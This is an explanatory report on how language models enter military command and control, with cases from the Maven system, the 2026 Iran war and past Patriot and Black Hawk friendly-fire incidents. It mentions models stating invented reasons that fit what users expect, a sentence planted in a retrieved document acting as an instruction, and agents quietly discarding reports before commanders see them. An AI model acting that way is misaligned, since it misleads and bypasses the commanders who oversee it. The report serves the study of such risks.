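# Risks of general-purpose AI in military command and control: friendly fire, unpredictability and human oversight

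## What is command and control, and what changes when a general-purpose model joins it?

Command and control (C2) is the people, procedures and systems by which a commander understands a situation, decides what to do about it and directs forces to do it. The term covers both running a whole campaign and giving a single order to fire. The commander's staff read reports, keep the map current, work out options and write orders, traditionally with a separate program for each task. Armed forces, including those of the United States and Ukraine, have begun to give their staffs general-purpose AI models, which a user can ask in ordinary language to do almost any of these tasks.

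Friendly fire, an attack on one's own or allied forces by someone who meant to hit the enemy, is one of the gravest errors a military staff can cause. So far, no one has publicly attributed such an attack to a language model. How a model might cause one depends on the steps between the first report of a target and the shot, and on how the model produces its answers.

### From a sensor report to an order to fire

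The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) describes a continuous cycle in which the commander understands the situation, visualises the desired result and a way to reach it, decides, and directs others through plans and orders. The cycle is meant to help the commander decide faster than the opponent. This largely explains the interest in AI, which the publication presents as a way to combine and analyse streams of data at the speed needed to win.

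A single strike is an example of the cycle. Suppose a drone's camera picks up a vehicle that might be an enemy rocket launcher, a few kilometres beyond the forward troops. The US manual on joint targeting, *JP 3-60* (2018), divides what follows into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain.

At the find step, the vehicle is only a detection. The staff compare it with the common operational picture, a shared display on which several headquarters see the same friendly, enemy and other forces. They may discard the detection, add the vehicle to a list of things nobody may strike, or keep looking. If the vehicle still seems worth pursuing, they pass it on as a potential target.

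To fix the target, the staff point more sensors at it, positively identify it, locate it precisely enough for a weapon, and estimate how long the chance to strike will last. They then track the vehicle by keeping a sensor on it as it moves. If the sensor loses the vehicle, the staff probably have to fix it again and may have to find it again.

Most of the deliberation happens in the fourth step, called "target". Officers check the proposed strike against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which set out when troops may use force. They also check the boundaries between units and make sure the area is clear of their own people. Then they draw up options, such as artillery now or an aircraft in twenty minutes. In planning a larger operation, the counterpart to such an option is a course of action, a way to achieve the mission that specifies which forces do what,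 where, when and with which weapons. The commander, or someone with delegated authority, selects an option, and the approval goes forward with the chosen way of striking.

At the engage step, the order goes to the unit that will fire, and the manual requires that those who fire receive and understand it. Combat identification is a further check, before the shot and during the engagement, on whether the picture of the objects in the area is accurate enough to justify firing. Finally, the staff assess whether the weapon hit and whether to strike again.

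Each step relies on the result of the one before it. If the fix step misidentifies a target, the approval rests on that error unless someone rechecks the sensor data, and there is often little time to do so. According to *JP 3-60*, an aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may complete the first five steps by itself, with much less coordination and a shorter approval. For fleeting targets, the commander should, according to the manual, balance the threat from the target against the possibility of friendly fire and harm to civilians.

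### Friendly fire and the three protections against it

Friendly fire, or fratricide, occurs when a shooter who intends to hit the enemy hits their own side or an ally. This definition excludes the deliberate killing of a comrade and the accidental firing of a rifle. Harm to civilians is a separate subject here, although the US Army text *Fratricide Avoidance* counts neutrals and noncombatants among the victims of fratricide.

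It is practical to treat harm to civilians and friendly fire separately, as *JP 3-60* does, because preventing them takes different work. To limit harm to civilians, planners estimate the damage a weapon will do around the point of aim, and the commander weighs it against the military gain. To avoid hitting friends, they need to know where friendly units are and where they are about to go. An army can in principle know this about its own units, and when it fires on them, the information usually existed somewhere but did not reach the person who needed it.

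*Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress after the Gulf War, describes the fatal shot in a friendly fire incident as usually the last in a series of mistakes. Armed forces therefore rely on several protections at once, and three matter most.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a coded radio exchange. A radar station, ship or fighter sends a query, and a device aboard a friendly aircraft returns the correct reply. A correct reply positively identifies a friend. A missing reply is much less conclusive, because the aircraft may be hostile, civilian, or friendly with a broken device. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that such systems sort contacts into friends and unknowns, and that other methods must then pick out the enemies among the unknowns. It added that most shooters would hesitate to fire merely because no reply came. IFF for aircraft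 dates from the Second World War, but armies were still developing an equivalent for ground vehicles in 1993.

Friendly units also report their own positions, and these reports supply the friendly symbols on the common operational picture. The weakness of this method is that some reports may never arrive. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, a paper on AI tools for commanders, that units with poor communications may not transmit their position or status accurately, while a single busy sensor can flood the picture with data from one area. An empty area on the display can therefore mean either that no friendly troops are there or that none have reported recently.

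The third protection is a set of coordination measures, the lines, zones and timings that define where and when a unit may fire without endangering its own side. Any weapon may fire into a free-fire area without further coordination. Anyone who wants to fire at a target short of a fire support coordination line must first coordinate with the headquarters that drew the line. For targets beyond it, the shooter coordinates with the other commanders whom the fire would affect. Such lines must move with the troops, and they protect people only while everyone uses the same version.

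The officer who approves a strike receives all three protections as data: a reply code, a symbol with a time beside it, and a line with a period of validity. A program that summarises or filters this data for the officer becomes part of the protection, whether or not anyone designed it for that purpose.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. They then train it further to act as an assistant that follows instructions. When someone types a question (the prompt), the model calculates how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The selection usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers.

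Predicting text well requires much of the knowledge and reasoning that went into the text, so even this simple procedure could be useful to a headquarters. The same procedure that completes a sentence can also write working computer code. But it has no built-in step for checking the finished sentence against the facts.

Training also ends well before anyone uses the model, so the training data can't show where a battalion was this morning. That information has to be supplied with the question, usually through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of reports or database records for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes its answer from the combined text. If the search misses the one report that mentions a friendly patrol, the answer will probably omit the patrol too. Freestone points out in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for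 Command*, a paper for the Australian Army, that programming languages keep instructions and data strictly apart, whereas a language model takes in the user's instruction and the retrieved documents as one body of text. A sentence planted in a document can therefore work as an instruction.

An agent is a language model with tools and a task. The model writes a request, such as to search a database or run a piece of code. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there, for as many rounds as the task takes. Some tools are programs that accept only messages in a fixed format. Freestone sees the danger here, because the agent has to convert a loosely worded request into exact values. His example is a request for a flight next Wednesday at around seven, which leaves both the date and the hour unclear. An order to send a drone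 to watch the bridge raises the same difficulty. The drone's software needs coordinates, a height and a duration, and if the river has two bridges, the agent will have to ask which one is meant or pick one.

Armies have long guarded against loose wording between people by using fixed formats for orders and having the receiver of a radioed order read it back so that the sender can catch a misunderstanding. Even so, Freestone notes that military orders rely on shared training and background to fill in what the words leave out.

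### Purpose-built and general-purpose systems

Computers have helped to identify targets for decades. A radar classifier, for example, takes measurements of a radar echo, such as speed, height and signal shape, and returns one label from a short list: fighter, helicopter, missile or unknown. Engineers can list every type of input it takes and every label it can return. They can test it on thousands of recorded echoes from known sources and count how often it makes each error, such as labelling a helicopter as a missile. A commander can use the resulting table of error rates to decide when a label is reliable enough to act on.

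Probasco and colleagues give another example of narrow scope, a tool that works out which ground an observer can see from a given point. The clearer the scope, they argue, the easier it is to make sure that a tool works within it, and the less likely people are to use it for something that nobody tested. But even a narrow tool can fail in new conditions. A program that learned to spot flooded buildings in images of Houston might not do well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. An error rate measured in a test applies only to similar conditions, and conditions in war are often different.

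A general-purpose model has no fixed list of inputs or outputs, because the user may ask it anything. Testers can still get a meaningful measure of its performance on a defined task, such as extracting grid references from patrol reports, but that measure will be of little use in predicting how well the model performs when the same officer asks it something else. Probasco and colleagues describe early demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identified enemy units, analysed intelligence, generated courses of action and sent commands directly to a vehicle. They warn that without clear limits on which tasks have been tested, operators will use the tool for untested ones, though they do not object to language models as such.

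Language models sometimes hallucinate, which means they confidently state things that their data do not support. A wrong label from a radar classifier looks just like a right one, but users can know from tests how often to expect it. A language model's false statement also looks like the true statements around it, with the same fluent prose and tone, and it often comes with reasons. Probasco and colleagues warn that the model may have made up those reasons too, and that the reasons tend to fit what the user expects to hear.

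### Four roles, in order of authority

How much this matters depends on the model's role. Developers and armed forces have proposed uses that fall roughly into four roles, each of which leaves people less to do between the model's output and its effect than the one before.

| Role | What the model produces | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting text | A summary, a briefing, the wording of an order | Check it against material they already have |
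| Answering questions about intelligence | A statement about the enemy, the terrain or friendly units | Decide whether to rely on it, perhaps without opening the reports behind it |
| Proposing plans or targets | Courses of action, a ranked list of targets, a weapon for each | Choose, change or reject |
| Sending instructions to other systems | A message that moves a sensor, a vehicle or a weapon | Approve each message, or supervise and step in |

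Freestone accepts language models for low-stakes work such as summarising, querying and translating, but advises against them wherever the task calls for a high level of trust or for autonomous decisions. However, the type of task does not determine the stakes. "Are any of our units within two kilometres of this point?" is a query, but if someone asks it during the fourth step of a strike, the answer takes the place of a check of friendly positions, and a wrong "no" could do as much harm as a bad plan. The second role therefore deserves more suspicion than its place on the scale suggests.

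In the third role, a commander still decides, but chooses among options the model has framed. The U.S. Air Force expects people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" alongside machines, especially in decisions about the use of force. It also wants airmen to train with the machines so that they develop some scepticism as well as trust.

The fourth role changes the engage step. If a gun crew is ordered to fire on a village where it knows a friendly company spent the night, it can question the order. But a program that receives the same coordinates in a correctly formatted message will normally carry out the order, unless its designers built in a check of friendly positions or a person has to confirm the message first.

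## Where are general-purpose models used in military planning and command today?

The best publicly documented system is the Maven Smart System, which US forces used widely in their 2026 air campaign against Iran. The US military also gives its staff a chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, for unclassified work and is developing agents for commanders and planners. Israel, Ukraine and China have comparable programmes, though some of the best-known systems are not language models. Most of the public information comes from officials who champion these systems, companies that sell them, or people who spoke to reporters anonymously. These sources often disagree about what the language model does.

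### What Maven brings together

Project Maven began as a narrow tool that the Pentagon set up in 2017 to sort drone footage from the Middle East using computer vision, software that recognises objects in images (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). Google worked on it first but withdrew in 2018 under pressure from its employees, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). CENTCOM is US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East.

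Palantir's version combines more than 150 data inputs, including radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The user sees them combined on a map of the battlefield, a version of the common operational picture. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems for this. In Maven, he said, an officer can pick a target on the screen, find out which friendly unit is best placed to strike it, get courses of action that specify munitions and direction of attack, and start the strike, all in one program.

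Using one system to track units and plan attacks could reduce or increase the risk of friendly fire. An officer who sees friendly units and targets on one map is more likely to notice that a patrol is too close to a target. But if the system has the wrong position for the patrol, the same error can affect the map, the choice of unit and the proposed direction of attack, and a second system that might have shown the correct position may no longer be in use.

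Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, a senior Pentagon official said at a conference covered in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). These figures count everyone who uses Maven for any purpose, so they don't show how many people query a language model. By the spring, every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region) was using the platform, according to the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump praises Palantir’s ‘war-fighting capabilities’ after Anthropic comparison*. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, a status that brings stable long-term funding. The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* reports that Palantir's contract has had a ceiling of $1.3 billion since May 2025.

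### Which language models have worked inside Maven, and what they did

Palantir connected Claude, Anthropic's language model, to Maven in late 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that until early 2026 Claude was the only AI model the Pentagon had authorised for classified settings.

Accounts of Claude's role in Maven range from clerical to central. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Claude quickly scanned and summarised documents, while Maven as a whole suggested targets and helped rank them. Defense One also considers Claude an add-on, reporting that it helped users operate Maven's other components but did not directly recommend targets. The publication adds that the components that combine data and assess damage are older than any language model.

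The BBC's sources described a larger role for Claude. According to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, analysts used Maven to organise satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials also often used the technology to write one-page briefs that went up the chain of command. Klare says Claude and Maven together produced lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and ranked them by strategic importance.

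These accounts may describe the same arrangement. Suppose an officer asks which missile batteries can reach a certain strait. The language model could turn the question into a database search, another component could rank the results, and the model could then write them up. One observer might say that Claude identified the targets, and another that it only operated the other software. The difference affects which errors are possible. A model that interprets the evidence can create a false target, but even one that only retrieves and summarises can omit a crucial report.

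The boldest claim, that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, is probably the least reliable. The Decoder repeats it from earlier reports. US forces did hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but Albergotti's sources describe target lists that Central Command had built up over decades. The reports may have credited Claude with targets that the whole system produced, or that were already on file.

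Claude drafted text and answered questions about intelligence. It also contributed to a system that proposes targets and courses of action, though how much is in dispute. None of these accounts describes Claude sending instructions to a weapon.

The Pentagon has since replaced Claude, after Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. It is unclear when this happened inside Maven. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said on 10 September 2026 that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The BBC's sources said that operations against Iran used Claude until about a week before the department announced that it had stopped using it. Both accounts can be true only if those operations used Claude outside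 Maven. The department later confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

The department now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, whose files anyone can download. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said this on television in October, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). Users who build applications choose the model. Maven therefore no longer has a single language model, and two headquarters may get different answers to the same question because they have chosen different models.

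The switch was probably not simple, although Sankar said that it had no operational impact. In March, two people familiar with the matter had told Reuters that Maven contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude, and one of them expected that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software, according to CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. A prompt that makes one model list every friendly unit near a target may get an incomplete list from another, so earlier tests of the workflow would not cover the new model. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both, but these opinions don't show how often each model is wrong.

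### Language models in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Stanley credited Maven with making this pace possible. Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson. The US military had also used Claude in the January operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

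Officials and Palantir mostly talk about the time the software saves. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check it against the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, people involved in a Pentagon investigation told reporters. Sankar claimed that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do that planning in four hours.

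Four hours for 1,000 strikes comes to about 14 seconds each, counting only the planner's time. According to Sankar, AI does not pick the targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that a human always makes the final decision on what to strike and when, as Harding reports in *AI at war in Iran* (2026). Neither man said how long reviewers spend on each strike. If the reviewers' time shrank as much as the planner's, they could hardly do more than glance at each target.

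On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The strike was not friendly fire, but it is the best-documented public example of how an incorrect record passes through Maven. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the targeting database still listed it as a military site. According to the Los Angeles Times, an analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The uncorrected entry went into Maven, and the site was among the recommended targets for the first day.

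Officials involved in the investigation said that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In March, Albergotti's sources had blamed the people who compiled the target lists. These explanations are compatible. People left an old entry uncorrected, the software passed it on, and some users wrongly assumed that it would flag outdated information. Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work.

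Targeting software could likewise miss a friendly unit's new position if the unit reported it to a system that the software did not read.

No one has publicly shown that a language model handled the Minab entry. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command declined in March to say whether AI had any role in the strike. Olson points out that "target identification" could mean flagging locations to hit or something much more modest, and that nobody has disclosed which. Officials have also not published the models' error rates or how often reviewers rejected a model's suggestion.

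When asked about one of its February 2024 strikes in Iraq and Syria, the military said it could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning, according to the monitoring group Airwars. If the records do not link a model's output to a strike, investigators of a friendly fire incident would also struggle to establish that link. The absence of a public case of friendly fire attributed to a language model is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred.

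### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil gives US service members and defence officials access to commercial language models for unclassified work. The platform added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. People typically use it to draft text and answer questions, the two roles that give a model the least authority.

One official who spoke to Vincent refuses to look at any product that the team has not run through AI at least once, partly to force people to learn the skill. Another complained that the platform could not be used inside an email inbox or connected to other software, and did not let the official build agents. This official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. In July, however, a GenAI.mil task force had already trained Pacific Fleet sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents.

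Armed forces normally classify their units' current positions, so nobody should be asking GenAI.mil where a friendly battalion is. It could still affect an operation through the documents staff prepare with it. If an officer uses it to shorten an unclassified procedure for requesting artillery fire, and the summary omits a condition such as a call to the neighbouring unit, the shorter version may end up in a checklist that troops follow in the field. Requiring every document to pass through AI creates more opportunities for such errors, though it also gives staff practice in spotting them.

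### Agent Network and Thunderforge

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network to turn intelligence into options for commanders faster. According to the official announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present their findings as options within seconds. DOW stands for Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The Pentagon's digital and AI office leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European Commands. Palantir provides the command-and-control software, and a smaller company, Lumbra, provides the technology that coordinates the agents. The department did not name a language model in the announcement.

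The network's role is to propose plans or targets. MeriTalk reported that it will recommend courses of action and will first be used in military decision-making and "predictive targeting". It will also speed up tasks that people now coordinate by hand across several systems. This could bring it close to sending instructions, depending on what the agents are allowed to do in those systems.

The department states that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. MeriTalk's account of the department's plans puts humans in "supervisory roles", which is a different arrangement. A human in the loop must approve each action, while a human on the loop supervises and can step in. The department's statement requires a human in the loop for strikes but doesn't specify which arrangement applies to earlier steps, such as discarding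 a report, merging two detections into one or leaving an option off the list. A commander can't reject an option for endangering a friendly unit if an agent has already discarded the report that shows the unit there.

The department also promises rigorous testing throughout development and fielding, but the announcement includes no test results and no maximum error rate for the agents. Speed is a central aim of the department's January 2026 AI strategy.

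Scale AI says an operational plan now takes two years to write and is often obsolete by the time it is printed. Planners would use the company's Thunderforge project to generate many versions of a plan, and AI agents would run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to test the assumptions behind each course of action. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (2026), Tadross and Jonker of Scale AI write that language models have so far mostly worked like junior staff, summarising emails and drafting memos. They want teams of agents instead, each with its own tools.

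Here too, the AI proposes plans, but agents also test them in simulation. The benefit depends on the simulation. If the simulation assumes that every friendly unit is where the plan puts it, a thousand runs will not show what happens when a unit is an hour late and still inside the area the artillery is about to hit.

Scale AI also describes a surveillance system that uses agents. When a cheap sensor detects something unusual, the system immediately directs a better sensor to look at it. This counts as sending instructions to other systems, though the instruction moves a sensor, not a weapon. The company wants commanders to shift from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", because reviewing all the data by hand would create what it calls a fatal bottleneck. Tadross and Jonker are selling the product, and they write partly in the future tense about what agents "will be designed" to do.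 Their article is therefore evidence of what the company aims to do, not of use in the field.

In January 2026 Anthropic proposed a use closer to weapons. It bid for a $100 million Pentagon project on drone swarms, offering to have Claude translate a commander's intent into digital instructions for a fleet of drones, according to Bloomberg reporting that Olson cites. The Pentagon rejected the bid. But the project's scope ran from "launch to termination", so at least some people in the department want software to send instructions to drones.

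### Allies, Israel and Ukraine

NATO has bought Maven, and some US allies use it to share intelligence with Washington, according to the BBC. Large parts of Maven work without a language model, so the purchase alone doesn't show that NATO officers use one for planning. If allies share a picture of the battlefield, an error introduced in one country's headquarters can reach another's. This matters for friendly fire because shooters often know least about the positions of allied units.

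Israel's Lavender, which often comes up in discussions of AI chatbots in war, is not a language model. It analysed surveillance data on people in Gaza, such as their social connections and where they had been, gave each person a score from 1 to 100, and flagged anyone above a certain threshold as a military target. Olson recounts that the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 reported that Lavender was wrong 10% of the time. Lavender is evidence of what can happen when officers act on a machine's list of targets. We can learn little from it about hallucination or how a model responds to a differently worded question, because it produced scores rather than text.

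*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) mentions Israel's Gospel and Ukraine's Delta, alongside Maven and Lavender, as AI-enabled decision-support systems. That label covers anything from a scoring formula to a chatbot, so it does not establish that Gospel or Delta contains a language model.

### China

Evidence from China consists mainly of what its armed forces have asked for. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. Many concern decision support, which the PLA sees as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. One request was to combine several "large foundation models" to work together on video, images, speech, text and code from news and government sources. Another was for the ability to control more than 80 aircraft or drones at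 once over distances of more than 200 miles, though not necessarily with a language model.

Most of the targeting requests dealt with the first three steps of the kill chain (finding, fixing and tracking targets), and a few dealt with assessing damage. Typical projects were small and had to deliver within three to six months, which suggests they were experiments more than finished command systems. The collection contains no classified documents, and a request does not show that anyone delivered the product or that a headquarters uses it.

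Research papers, patents and purchase records give some detail on the Chinese military's work with language models. According to *Artificial Eyes*, a study by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, Chinese military researchers and two civilian universities published a paper in June 2024 on a model for analysing open-source intelligence, built on Meta's Llama. In December 2024 a state-owned defence institute applied for a patent on training a model with intelligence from human sources, intercepted signals and imagery, to support decisions during operations. The PLA very likely adopted models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. The evidence that it uses them for intelligence is weaker. It rests on a defence contractor's claim to have supplied such a tool, and Recorded Future cautions that sellers have reason to exaggerate.

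These uses are mostly drafting intelligence products and answering questions, with some ambition to recommend decisions. Chinese researchers have doubts similar to those of Western critics. The June 2024 study found that current language models hallucinate too seriously to be used directly on open-source intelligence. In February 2024, researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science warned that the limits of ChatGPT-like technology in command and control could have catastrophic consequences, although they also expected the technology to bring large improvements. How far the PLA has moved from such studies to everyday use remains unclear.

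| System | Role | Stated human check | What is not publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Drafting, answering questions and proposing targets and courses of action | People select and approve every target | What the language models contributed to particular strikes, how often they erred, and how long reviewers took |
| GenAI.mil | Drafting and answering questions | Users judge the output before passing it on; no separate check is documented here | How much of its output ends up in plans and procedures |
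| Agent Network | Proposing courses of action and targets | Commanders stay in charge of every decision | Which language models it uses, what the agents may filter out unasked, and any test results |
| Thunderforge | Proposing and testing plans | Commanders supervise "on the loop" | Whether any headquarters relies on it for real plans |
| Chinese military programmes | Drafting and answering questions, with plans for decision support | Military researchers recommend that people and models work together | Which tools are in regular use, and whether any influence orders |

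## What causes friendly fire when no language model is involved?

The mistakes that lead to friendly fire are mostly ordinary, such as a radio code that does not arrive, a position that nobody passes on or a decision made within a minute. Many had happened before, in exercises or earlier in the same deployment, without killing anyone. They have led both fighter pilots who flew past their targets to look at them and missile crews whose systems were mostly automated to fire on friendly forces.

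### Two helicopters over northern Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, in clear weather, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Controllers on an AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew directs other aircraft, were monitoring the same airspace and had marked the helicopters as friendly on their screens about an hour earlier.

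The helicopters were sending the wrong IFF Mode I code for the zone, and no controller told their pilots. The helicopters and the fighters were also using different radio frequencies. The day's flight schedule listed Black Hawks in the zone but gave no times or routes. At 10:12 the helicopters flew among mountains and vanished from the AWACS radar. One officer pointed this out by sending a blinking arrow to a superior's screen, but the superior took no action, and the arrow disappeared automatically after a minute. Another controller assumed that the helicopters had landed and got permission to remove the symbols marking them as friendly.

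About a minute later the lead fighter pilot reported a slow, low contact, and the controller replied that he had nothing there. Both fighters queried the contact by IFF. They got no correct reply in Mode I, and only a momentary correct reply in the encrypted Mode IV. By 10:25 the helicopters' signals were back on the AWACS screens, at the place the pilots were reporting, but still no controller said the contacts might be friendly.

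The lead pilot flew past at about 450 knots and mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, Soviet-designed attack helicopters that Iraq flew. His wingman also flew past and radioed that he saw two. He later said he had meant two helicopters, not that he was confirming the type. The rules of engagement required the pilots to try to establish the helicopters' nationality, but they fired at 10:30 without doing so.

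Eight minutes passed between the first report and the first missile, long enough for anyone on the AWACS to speak up. The crew had information on their screens that would have stopped the attack, but nobody thought it was their job to pass it on. The Air Force's investigators found that the crew did not think they were responsible for controlling Army helicopters.

### How Patriot decided what it was looking at

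Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. Its radar follows objects in the air, called tracks, and its computer classifies each track by how it flies and other signs. According to MIT Technology Review, the crew see these classifications as icons on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless a person stops it.

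John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and tracks are easier to confuse. When it entered service in 1984, the Army advised crews not to use automatic mode. But a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to work through every step, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. The crews' apparent success led the Army to trust the mode.

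In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system's task was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, but it had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary. Within two weeks, Patriot batteries had shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. These were the only friendly targets among the 11 that US Patriot units engaged in the campaign. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

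### The Tornado

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), as the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles found around the world, though they could have been limited to the known threat from Iraq. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They queried it by IFF and got no reply.

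The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit did not show every failure of that kind. The airmen could use the procedure for flying with a broken IFF only if they knew theirs was broken. The battery on the ground could query the encrypted mode, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The British board of inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a failed power supply might have disabled Mode 1 as well.

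The computer had also used the lack of an IFF reply as one criterion for classifying the track as hostile. When the crew queried the Tornado and heard nothing, the silence probably seemed to confirm the symbol on the screen, although both came partly from the same broken device.

A wider view of the airspace might have saved the Tornado. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British account calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked on its own, whatever mode its computer was in. The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

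US Central Command concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but found the rules too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that Patriot had misclassified. The planners who set the return route had also not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

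### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They had the batteries keep their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode, so no missile could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April the Patriot system showed an incoming ballistic missile. By Hawley's account, the track was false and came from electromagnetic interference with the radar. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for a launch, but he either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the missile neared the supposed target, its seeker switched on and detected a US Navy F/A-18. The missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

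According to a press report reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Central Command gave a simpler explanation, that the battery had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. If Hawley is right instead, a working IFF on the jet would not have stopped the launch, because the track on the screen was not the jet. Checking that the area was clear of friendly aircraft might have stopped it.

Hawley's account also shows how a safeguard can create a new hazard. Because the launchers were on standby, an order that sounded like preparation had the effect of an order to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

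### What the Army had taught its crews to trust

The Army had reason to expect such errors. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had repeatedly shown Patriot confusing one kind of track with another. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the training courses did not include the warnings. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question".

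Patriot crews trained largely through drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key posts. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training. Crews relied too heavily on the machine's output, which psychologists call automation bias, partly because the Army had taught them to.

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. Mode IV IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Patriot, AWACS aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships did not reliably share or match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack much better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training, and creating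 safe corridors for returning aircraft.

*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that an Army briefing had reached similar conclusions that year. The briefing recommended operating Patriot manually. According to the briefing, exercises in the region had already shown that the system positively identified too few aircraft.

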